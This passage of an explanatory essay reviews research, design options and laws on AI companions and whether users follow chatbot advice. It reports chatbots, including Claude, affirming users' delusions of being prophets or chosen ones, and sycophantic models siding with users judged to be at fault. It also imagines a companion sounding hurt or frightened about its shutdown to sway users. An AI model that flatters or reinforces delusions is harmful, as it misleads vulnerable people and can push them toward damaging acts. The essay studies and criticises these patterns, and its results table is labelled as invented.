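Klee has also reported on people who lost touch with reality during spiritual conversations with chatbots. The two cases here are individual accounts from the men's wives. One man used a chatbot to write messages to his wife, then began asking it philosophical questions. He came to believe that he could save the universe and that someone was spying on him, and the marriage ended. Another man, in Missouri, became convinced through ChatGPT that an approaching storm was an apocalyptic event. He drove off to rescue people and disappeared. His car turned up months later, but nobody found him.

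We can't tell from such reports how often this happens, or whether these men would have become delusional without a chatbot. Klee says some of the people affected had no diagnosed mental illness, but an illness can begin before anyone diagnoses it. The transcripts that Sharma and colleagues analysed do show that an AI sometimes encourages such beliefs. In one group of severe cases, users claimed to be prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users then made bigger claims and asked Claude to confirm those too.

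A search for authority projection could miss some conversations in which the AI influences what the user does. A man who thinks he is a prophet may never tell the AI that it knows better than he does, because he believes he has special knowledge himself. He treats the AI as a witness, but its agreement can still persuade him to act.

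## Measuring whether people act on what an AI tells them

If Ana's AI companion tells her to resign, the transcript won't show whether she did, or whether she would have resigned anyway. Researchers can estimate an adviser's influence by randomly assigning people to different advisers, or to none, and then finding out what they did.

### One conversation and a follow-up

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial of this kind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice.

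Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen subject. Its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and practical suggestions, and whether they included the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the control condition, people talked about their hobbies and interests.

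In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, only about 16 percentage points more than the 59.5% of the hobby group who said the same. GPT-4o kept making suggestions to the hobby group too, and a person could truthfully report following its advice after trying a board game they already meant to buy.

Even the 16 points don't measure the share of people whose behaviour the AI changed, because the hobby group got fewer suggestions, and those were about different things. Someone who discussed a quarrel with a sister may have been about to ring her anyway. To measure the AI's effect, the researchers would have needed a group with similar problems and no adviser, and they would have had to ask everyone "Did you ring your sister?" instead of "Did you follow the advice?"

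Of the three things that varied between the advice conditions, only giving the chatbot personal information clearly changed how many people said they followed the advice. The share rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the uncertainty range for the increase runs from almost zero to about eight points. The chatbot didn't give more advice when it had this information, so the advice probably suited people better. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with months of memories could have a larger effect, which is plausible but untested.

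They also conclude that people don't become more careful when more is at stake. A language model rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the main piece of advice was, and people followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. But the estimate leaned towards less compliance at higher stakes, and the margin of error barely included zero difference. Compliance was more clearly linked to the severity of the problem. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, while the share fell to 62% for the most severe ones. The study didn't assign people to problems of differing severity, so the advice itself may explain some of this. For example, "see a doctor" is high-stakes advice that most people would be right to take.

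Two of the trial's correlations are relevant to the comparison with prayer. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, much as believers give weight to unplanned thoughts, but a surprising suggestion may also be one the person hasn't tried yet. Religious believers followed the advice more often than other people, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background differences. Practice in listening for guidance might carry over to chatbots, but the trial didn't measure prayer or absorption, and believers may be more willing to say they took advice.

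The researchers detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. These results don't support the idea that users do better by obeying the chatbot, as Raz's normal justification thesis would require. They aren't strong evidence against it either, because good advice about a job might take more than three weeks to make anyone happier.

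A single session with GPT-4o differs from using a companion. The model had no history with the participants, the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution, and a second model screened out harmful replies. So we can't tell from the trial whether people follow a companion's advice more after a month, ask it about smaller and smaller matters, or stop asking their friends. The trial also didn't record which way participants were leaning before the conversation, so we can't identify anyone who gave up their own view.

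### Trust without a change in behaviour

A later experiment used real money and did record people's initial choices. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked about 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those with an adviser gave a provisional split before the conversation.

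People found the AI far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but its advice had no clear effect on how much they donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. People's provisional split of the money strongly predicted their final one. A company that asks users how much they trust its chatbot may therefore learn little about whether they act on its advice.

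The AI had mostly adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. If an adviser moves towards the user's position, the user has little to defer to. The AI could still have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, which the averages would not show. Dividing a prize that one probably won't win is also much easier than deciding whether to leave a job.

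### Advice that agrees with the user

A sycophantic AI can influence someone who doesn't defer to it. If Ana already thinks her boss is unfair and her AI companion agrees, she may become more certain of that opinion without giving up her own judgement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first tested 11 language models on requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the person asking in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong.

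Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers in this comparison came from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Their own experiment avoids this problem because its human advisers talked privately to one person. The AI still endorsed the person's plan more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for humans.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, people chatted live with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much the agreeable replies shifted people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

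| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing things meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people could rely on their own memories. Most outcomes were intentions, but people in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

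People also rated replies from the version that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted that version more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Epley's volunteers credited God with opinions they had just formed, and a user whose AI repeats her view can likewise mistake it for a second opinion.

These experiments can't show whether agreement made people surer or criticism made them doubt themselves, because they didn't include a neutral AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the agreeable AI felt more certain of their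 views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. In a separate single-conversation study of 1,099 people, those who talked to the agreeable AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral AI.

The critical AI may therefore have caused much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, by making people reconsider. Or people may take a neutral reply as agreement, which Cheng and colleagues say often happened when they tried one. Either way, an AI that merely stops flattering Ana may not make her think again about her boss.

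In the three-week study, people with the agreeable AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than the other groups did, but those intentions didn't grow over the 12 conversations. Only people's feeling that the AI understood them grew, and it did so in both the agreeable and neutral groups, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier chats. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this feeling declined. The results may differ because everyone in the three-week study discussed personal dilemmas, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy. If the three-week result is right, people can come to feel better understood by an AI without becoming more inclined to follow its advice.

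Repeated agreement affected where people wanted to go for advice. By the end, people who used the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although both groups spent as much time with others.

### A chatbot between patients and their doctors

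An AI's advice can also change how much weight people give to someone else's advice. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online with one of 117 doctors, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients who received the link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

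The chatbot was more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58% of its replies.

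Doctors' decisions then shifted in the same direction. Among patients who received the link, the share of visits ending in a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower (average 87%), and the share with a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher (average 23%). If the link affected only the people who used it, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points.

The evidence that patients obeyed their doctors less is weaker. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Doctors who saw patients with the link also reported lower adherence. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show no clear difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Patients may have felt less obliged to follow the doctor's advice but followed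 it anyway.

The chatbot seems to have had its influence earlier, while doctor and patient were still deciding what to do. The changes were much larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere than among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. For example, a patient might ask whether she really needs an antibiotic, and a receptive doctor might agree that she doesn't.

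This takes some authority away from the doctor, but it doesn't necessarily give the chatbot authority in Raz's sense. The patient may now be weighing two opinions instead of letting the doctor's settle the matter, which could be good for her in a country where doctors often overprescribe. Or she may have started treating the chatbot's word as final. The same uncertainty arises if Ana stops listening to her sister about her job. To tell which has happened, a researcher would have to see what Ana does when the companion's advice conflicts with her own reasons as well as her sister's.

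### Labels, warmth and human-like style

If people follow advice because they sense someone there, the same advice should have more effect when it seems to come from a person or a friend. Cheng and colleagues tested both possibilities in the disputes they asked people to imagine. People trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when told that a human had written it than when they thought an AI had, but this didn't change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Rewriting the reply in a warm, informal, human-like style made no clear difference to those judgements either.

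Labels had a similar effect on ratings of financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation better when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. This comparison covers only ratings, and the donation experiment gives reason not to assume that people's behaviour follows their ratings.

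Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured decisions as well as opinions in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 UK adults whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments in terms of their job or hobbies.

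Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor personal references made a detectable difference. The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made it less persuasive, while adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. Everyone heard the experts first and the AI last, and nobody heard the counterarguments from another source, so the experiment can't show that people preferred an AI to experts. They may have found the counterarguments convincing.

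*CompanionSim* (2026) reports that Americans who read simulated conversations found companion-like chatbots slightly less likable and had less confidence in their competence. In an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more human-like design made a chatbot seem more human, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. The design didn't make the chatbot seem more human in Egypt, India or Japan, so a company's test results from one country may not apply elsewhere.

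There is some evidence that a chatbot's style can affect behaviour indirectly. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 360 people made donation decisions after talking to chatbots whose wording suggested different personalities. The wording affected donations partly through people's emotions, and the researchers worry that a chatbot could get people to comply more by making them feel bad. A companion that sounded hurt when Ana ignored its advice might influence her in this way, although people can give in to guilt without thinking that the companion knows best.

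These experiments are evidence against the idea that a friendly tone or a human label makes people obey a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about a companion that someone has known for a year, because they all involved short encounters and warmth isn't the same as perceived agency. A chatbot that praises every question may seem friendly without seeming to have views of its own, and users in close relationships with companions saw more agency in those that disagreed with them.

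### Competence and personal fit

Competence is the better-supported explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received hints from either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant. When they got feedback, their reliance on the unhelpful assistant's hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on the helpful assistant's hints stayed at around 30%. There was no such decline without feedback. Ana rarely gets such feedback on advice about her job.

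People may also follow AI advice because it is often good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. They ranked the replies from two OpenAI models above the most popular human comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. Nobody tried the advice out, so the rankings reflect only how it read.

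In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent were more likely to follow it, while emotional trust in it had no clear link to their decisions. But they answered the trust questions after deciding, so some may have called the assistant competent to justify changing their minds.

Personalization seems to matter when it changes the advice itself. People followed the advice of Luettgau and colleagues' chatbot slightly more when it could use their circumstances to decide what to suggest. Yazan and colleagues' assistant only mentioned people's backgrounds while making the same arguments, and this didn't change their decisions. A companion that remembers Ana's savings and her contract could give her advice she has better reason to take. Comparing her career to a voyage because it remembers she likes sailing would make less difference.

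On present evidence, competence and personal fit explain compliance better than perceived agency does. The evidence for both is modest, because personal information added only four points and perceived competence was only correlated with compliance. None of these experiments varied how much agency users perceived in an established companion while keeping its advice the same, then checked whether users abandoned a preference they had already stated.

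Perceived agency could still matter a lot by affecting whom people ask for advice. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with one that acted like a coach. If Ana enjoys talking to her companion and brings it ten decisions a month instead of one, it will influence more of her decisions even if she is no more likely to follow any given piece of advice.

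## Choosing design changes and testing them

In short experiments, people followed a plain assistant about as readily as a warm one, so making a companion less friendly may not reduce its authority. Designers should first identify the problem. If Ana can't sleep until she has typed out her day, the problem is dependence, and a limit on late-night sessions might help. A time limit won't help if she resigns because the companion told her to, since she can read that advice in ten seconds.

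Most of the evidence on the options below is indirect. It tends to concern attachment or trust, and provides little information about whether a design change stops people from following bad advice without making them ignore good advice too.

### Presentation and warmth

Chat interfaces copy messaging apps. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) describes how the user and the program take turns, replies stream in like speech, and blinking dots make computation look like reflection. In January 2026, Claude's notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. The paper proposes using the pause before a reply to show animations of how the model works, or to draw attention to the data, workers and energy behind it, which might lead users to see the program as a product rather than a conversation partner.

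Presentation affects how people think of AI, although Chen and colleagues' companion video made no clear difference to how often people followed a model's answers. The animations could also backfire, because a display of elaborate processing might make a model look more competent, and competence seems to matter more than perceived agency in getting people to follow advice.

So and colleagues accept that their designs would add friction, but cite earlier research in which showing people several replies reduced over-reliance. Showing several replies seems more promising for Ana. If she saw one reply in favour of resigning and another against, she would have to choose between them, although she might just pick the one she liked.

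Making a companion less relationship-seeking should reduce attachment and flattery, since both were higher with the warm versions of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot. It would also give users less comfort, and the coldest version put some people off. A company can't rely on written instructions to limit its companion's warmth, because users can persuade a model to ignore them. A companion that flatters less may also seem more like someone with views of its own.

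A company can instead keep the friendly tone and remove particular behaviours, such as those covered by California's new law on children and companion chatbots. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or praising the child excessively.

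The original version of an earlier California bill, SB 243, targeted a subtler technique. It would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A sudden declaration of affection could be such a reward, and it is also the kind of unplanned reply that makes a companion seem to have a mind of its own.

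### Training and memory

Companies could train models on how people rate advice later, as well as at the time. For example, a company might ask Ana two weeks after a conversation whether she did what the companion suggested and whether she would want the same reply again. Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up survey shows that people will answer such questions. Sharma and colleagues found lower ratings in conversations where users regretted something they had done, so delayed ratings should help identify some replies that people like at first but later regret using, such as a furious letter to a boss.

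Ratings collected two weeks later would still miss some cases. Users who had adopted a false belief gave high ratings, and two more weeks of believing it wouldn't change that. Someone who has come to depend on the companion may approve of everything it does. People also defend drastic choices. A user who has resigned on the companion's advice may praise that advice to avoid admitting that they gave up a good job for nothing. Independent reviewers could judge a sample of the same conversations, but this would be slow and would mean showing strangers very private material.

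Memory can help a companion tailor its advice to the user, but it did little to make Kirk and colleagues' chatbot seem like a friend. Removing memory would therefore probably make the advice worse without weakening the bond much, at least in the first month.

Over a longer period, a companion's memory can become unrepresentative. If Ana writes only on bad days, the companion has a record of forty bad days and no good ones, and its advice to resign will look well founded. A more selective memory might help. The companion could keep her notice period and what she has said she wants from a job, discard the pet names, and let her read and correct what it keeps.

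SB 1119 is stricter about children's use. For users under 16, memory of earlier conversations will be off unless a parent turns it on. Companies may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if they have controls that stop it from weakening their safety measures, for instance by leading the companion to return to a topic the company considers risky.

### Handing a decision back

Many questions mix facts with values. If Ana asks her companion whether to leave her job, the answer depends partly on how long her savings would last, which the companion can calculate, and partly on whether she values security more than free evenings, which only she can decide. The companion could answer the factual part and ask her questions about the rest, as members of a Quaker clearness committee do. OpenAI announced a similar approach in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT should help users think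 through questions like whether to break up with a boyfriend instead of answering them.

People disagree about whether such questions help. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, a study by Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), eight Korean Christians kept prayer diaries for two weeks. The researchers then showed 21 people sketches of four imaginary AI tools for prayer. One man from the diary study had tried a ChatGPT-based tool that wrote his prayers and found it left him no room to think. He preferred a Bible app that asked what he thought about a verse. But when a woman in the later interviews saw a sketch of a chatbot that asks probing questions about prayers, she called it "a bit scary", like an interview with a very analytical person.

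A companion can also steer someone through its choice of questions. "What would you miss about the job?" and "What is keeping you there?" prompt Ana to think about different things. Sometimes a person just wants an opinion, and a question doesn't help. If Ana asks whether an email sounds rude, asking what rudeness means to her doesn't give her the opinion she wants.

### Reminders and breaks

New York requires AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. State legislator Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people start to treat a chatbot like a human even though they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts this process.

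Bores is right that people can know one thing and feel another, but this is also why reminding them that a chatbot isn't a real person may achieve little. Many people with close ties to a chatbot already say this. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an AI label also didn't make a reply clearly less persuasive.

A reminder about the advice might do more. When Ana asks what to do about her boss, the app could add, "This reply uses only your side of the story." She may have forgotten that, and it gives her a reason to be careful. She would probably stop reading the reminder if it appeared every evening, so the company should save it for decisions that are hard to undo.

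Breaks limit the time people spend with a companion, which matters if they would otherwise have slept or seen friends. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most of them had used it for work, and a break of a few minutes may not reduce loneliness. A timer can also go off during a crisis, and someone who reaches the limit can open another company's app.

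A break meant to reduce deference should come before a decision rather than after a set number of minutes. For example, the companion could save Ana's resignation letter as a draft until the morning.

### Updates and shutdowns

Some users have grieved when a companion disappeared or suddenly changed character. A company can give several weeks' notice, explain what will change and who decided it, let users export their conversations, and keep the old version available alongside the new one for a while. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that China's draft rules on companions called for companies to handle shutdowns transparently and responsibly. A plain explanation might also make users less likely to treat an update as part of the companion's own story, as some did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

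Keeping an old model running costs money, and the old model may be the one that flatters people most. A long farewell could also deepen people's attachment to the companion, especially if it announces its own shutdown and sounds frightened, so the company should make the announcement instead.

Users' grief shows that abrupt changes hurt some people, but it doesn't show whether advance notice helps. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to receive either two days' or four weeks' notice of the same update, then asking both groups a month later how they were doing.

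### Limits people set for themselves

Some people have already tried a few of these changes at home. For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Muslim families in Bangladesh about how family members guide one another. One mother, worried that people could become emotionally dependent on AI, set up her children's AI to respond critically instead of agreeing with everything, and to sound professional and less like a friend. She chose to reduce both sycophancy and relationship-seeking without a researcher suggesting it, but this is a single account and doesn't show whether the settings worked.

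Another woman said she took every problem to ChatGPT and sometimes asked it whether her own thoughts were correct. When a teacher told her that her son was inattentive, ChatGPT suggested that she spend more time with him and tell him stories. She did, and says he improved. Following this advice was reasonable, since she had little to lose and could see the result. Her habit of checking her own thoughts with ChatGPT is more worrying.

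The families gave different people authority over different subjects. Older relatives often guided younger ones on religion but took their advice about scams. When a caller offered one man a 67,000 taka refund from his Hajj travel agency and asked for bank information, he rang his daughter, who recognised the fraud.

Biswas and colleagues think such trust can spread, so that the relative who spots scams becomes the person to ask about money in general. Trust in a companion could spread in the same way, from questions about Ana's notice period to whether she should forgive her sister. Biswas and colleagues suggest that an AI should state its uncertainty, offer other interpretations, and then return the question to the people involved, but they didn't test this design.

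The Korean Christians were more concerned with doing their own praying. One of Kwon and colleagues' sketches showed a tool that searches a person's messages and photos for things to be thankful for. A participant objected that people should do this reflecting themselves. Yet 14 of the 21 participants said they were willing to use the tool, more than for any of the other three, so a company that measured only demand would have missed the objection. Nobody used a working version, so participants were only guessing whether they would use it.

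Kwon and colleagues see promise in tools whose workings users can't explain. In another of their sketches, a printer produces one of the user's old prayers at seemingly random moments, although software has picked it to suit the user's current concerns. They think this leaves people free to find their own meaning in the prayer. Of the four designs, this one probably carries the greatest risk that users will treat the software as an authority. Believers often take an unplanned message that fits their troubles as a sign, and here a company's software would be choosing the message. Telling users how the software chooses would reduce the risk, but it would probably also make the printer less appealing.

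Kwon and colleagues also argue that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate choice. A company that sells AI can easily forget this option. A prayer app could have no chatbot, and a companion could decline to interpret signs or tarot cards for someone about to make a decision.

### Checks modelled on discernment

A companion could offer three checks, drawn from religious discernment, before a user makes a decision that is hard to undo. These checks appear to be untested with AI companions.

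| Check | What the companion would do for Ana | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Save her resignation letter and bring it up again in three days | A job offer expires, or she pastes the letter into an email |
| Ask someone affected | Suggest that she talk to her partner, who shares the rent | Her partner wants her to stay for selfish reasons, or she has reason to fear him |
| Compare the decision with her stated values | Show her what she wrote in a calm week about what she wants from work | Her values have changed, or she wrote what sounded good |

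The companion shouldn't run these checks itself. If it summarises Ana's values, it can slant the summary, so it should show her exact words and the date she wrote them. She should write them before the question of resigning comes up, because her idea of what she has always valued may shift to fit her current opinion. The idea Epley's volunteers had of God's views shifted in the same way. If the companion scripts Ana's conversation with her partner, she may come away with the companion's opinion again.

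Talking to another person is probably the most useful of the three, because that person may know something Ana and the companion don't. It is also the most dangerous to automate. If a companion tells everyone to consult their partner, it will sometimes tell a woman who is planning to leave a man she fears to discuss her plans with him. The companion should let the user choose whom to ask, and drop the suggestion if she says that talking to someone isn't safe.

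All three checks would slow down good decisions as well as bad ones. If Ana has thought about resigning for two years and the companion has only helped her with the wording, waiting another three days would only inconvenience her.

### The case for leaving users alone

Ana is an adult, and she may like a companion that takes her side because it cheers her up after work. Obstructing her choices can violate her autonomy as much as steering them. The measured harm is also modest so far. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial had the same emotional health whether they used warm or cold chatbots, so an overly restrictive fix could easily do the average user more harm than good.

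For some people, the comfort of an AI companion is hard to replace. One of Kwon and colleagues' participants expected to tell an AI things that are hard to share with other people. Someone with no friends nearby may open a companion app at night because nobody else is awake. Telling this person every few hours that no human is there could make them feel lonelier or ashamed, and a forced break would leave them alone with whatever they were trying to escape. A trial of reminders should specifically recruit isolated people, because an average across all users could hide harm to them.

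These are good objections to hard limits on adults, but a much weaker defence of flattery. A company has to choose some manner for its model, and telling Ana that she is right whatever she has done doesn't respect her judgement. For most other changes, a sensible compromise is a default that adults can switch off. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a limit should come with an explanation of its reason, its scope and when to reconsider it, so that people can argue with it.

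### What the law requires

By December 2026, several governments had rules that apply to companions, though most of these rules deal with disclosure, crises or children.

| Where | Main requirements for companions | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | A notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continuing use | 5 November 2025 |
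| California, SB 243 | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 | For children, default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, no push notifications, and measures against flattery and against encouraging emotional reliance | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
| China | Detecting emotional distress, intervening in crises and limiting excessive use | 15 July 2026 |
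| European Union | Telling people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), applies to adults as well as children. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law. Someone who chats for 20 minutes every evening will see the opening notice and never reach the three-hour one.

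Under California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*), adults get a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's reminders for minors with broader duties. The deletion of the reminders has no start date of its own, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so there may be no reminder rule for minors in the first half of 2027.

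Under SB 1119, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections. It must also assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion. Independent auditors must later report how the company tested whether its safety measures work. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the companion is released after that date. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most firms that sell only companions.

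China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style in ongoing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They aim to curb emotional dependency, according to Xinhua (2026). Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins. The draft also included a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

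Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the draft to an official September 2025 list of AI risks, which included dependence on humanlike AI and its ability to influence users' behaviour.

The EU rule in the table comes from the AI Act, which has no separate chapter on companions. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm. Of all these rules, this ban comes closest to addressing authority over adults' choices. It might apply if a companion pretended to be heartbroken to stop Ana from switching to a cheaper one, and she ended up in serious debt. It wouldn't apply if she asked the companion for its opinion, got an honest one and obeyed it.

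### What companies promise

OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The company had already added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. That October, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests can show whether ChatGPT's replies encourage dependence, but not what users do afterward.

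Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It says Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it, and that when someone does rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse this on reflection. It also says Claude can provide emotional support while helping the person find support elsewhere.

It is reasonable to judge people's reliance on an AI companion by whether they would endorse it on reflection. This standard allows for deference that serves them well, but it is hard to apply within a chat, because someone who thinks the AI knows best may sincerely endorse relying on it. A company also needs to measure whether users can still tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

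### A test with good and poor advice

Suppose a company wants to know whether handing decisions back to users makes them better at telling good advice from poor advice. It recruits people who already use its companion and randomly assigns them to the old design or the new one. Within each group, it randomly gives people good advice or poor but harmless advice about a choice they face. The poor advice might be to open a savings account that pays slightly less interest than a similar one. Outside experts decide beforehand which advice is good. Two weeks later, researchers ask people which account they opened and tell those who got the poor advice about the better account.

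These are invented results:

| | Old design | New design | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed good advice | 78% | 76% | −2 points |
| Followed poor advice | 62% | 48% | −14 points |
| Gap between them | 16 points | 28 points | +12 points |

The company wants to know whether the 12-point change in the gap is real or due to chance. The number of people it needs in each of the four groups is:

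n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] ÷ d²

Here, d is the change to detect, written as 0.12, and the four values of p are the shares of people in each group who follow the advice. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true change of this size. Each p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no result varies from person to person.

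n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.2356 + 0.1824 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 457

So the company needs about 460 people per group, or 1,840 in total. If a fifth of recruits don't answer the follow-up, it has to recruit about 2,300, which is the size of Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

Detecting only the 14-point fall in following poor advice would take about 195 people in each of two groups. Detecting the change in the gap would take more people because it combines four uncertain percentages. A 6-point change would also take roughly four times as many people per group as a 12-point one.

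Even 460 people per group would be too few to show that people follow good advice as often with the new design. The margin of error on the 2-point fall would be about 5 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,400 people in each of the two groups that receive good advice.

A company that aimed only for lower compliance could make its product worse. Suppose it attached a stern warning to every reply, and users then followed good advice 64% of the time and poor advice 48% of the time, both down 14 points. If half the advice was good, average compliance would fall from 70% to 56%, compared with 62% under the new design. The warning would look more successful, but users would be no better at telling good advice from poor and would miss out on much more of the good advice.

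A wider gap isn't always an improvement either. If 900 of every 1,000 pieces of advice are good, the new design leads people to follow 18 fewer good ones and 14 fewer poor ones. That is an improvement only if avoiding a poor piece of advice matters more than following a good one. It probably does when people are deciding whether to resign, but it may not when they are choosing a savings account.

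To find out whether the companion has authority, the researchers should also ask people before the conversation which option they prefer and how strongly. Someone with no preference may follow poor advice just because the accounts look equally good to them. The researchers should count the people who gave up a strong preference, backed by good reasons, because the companion told them to.
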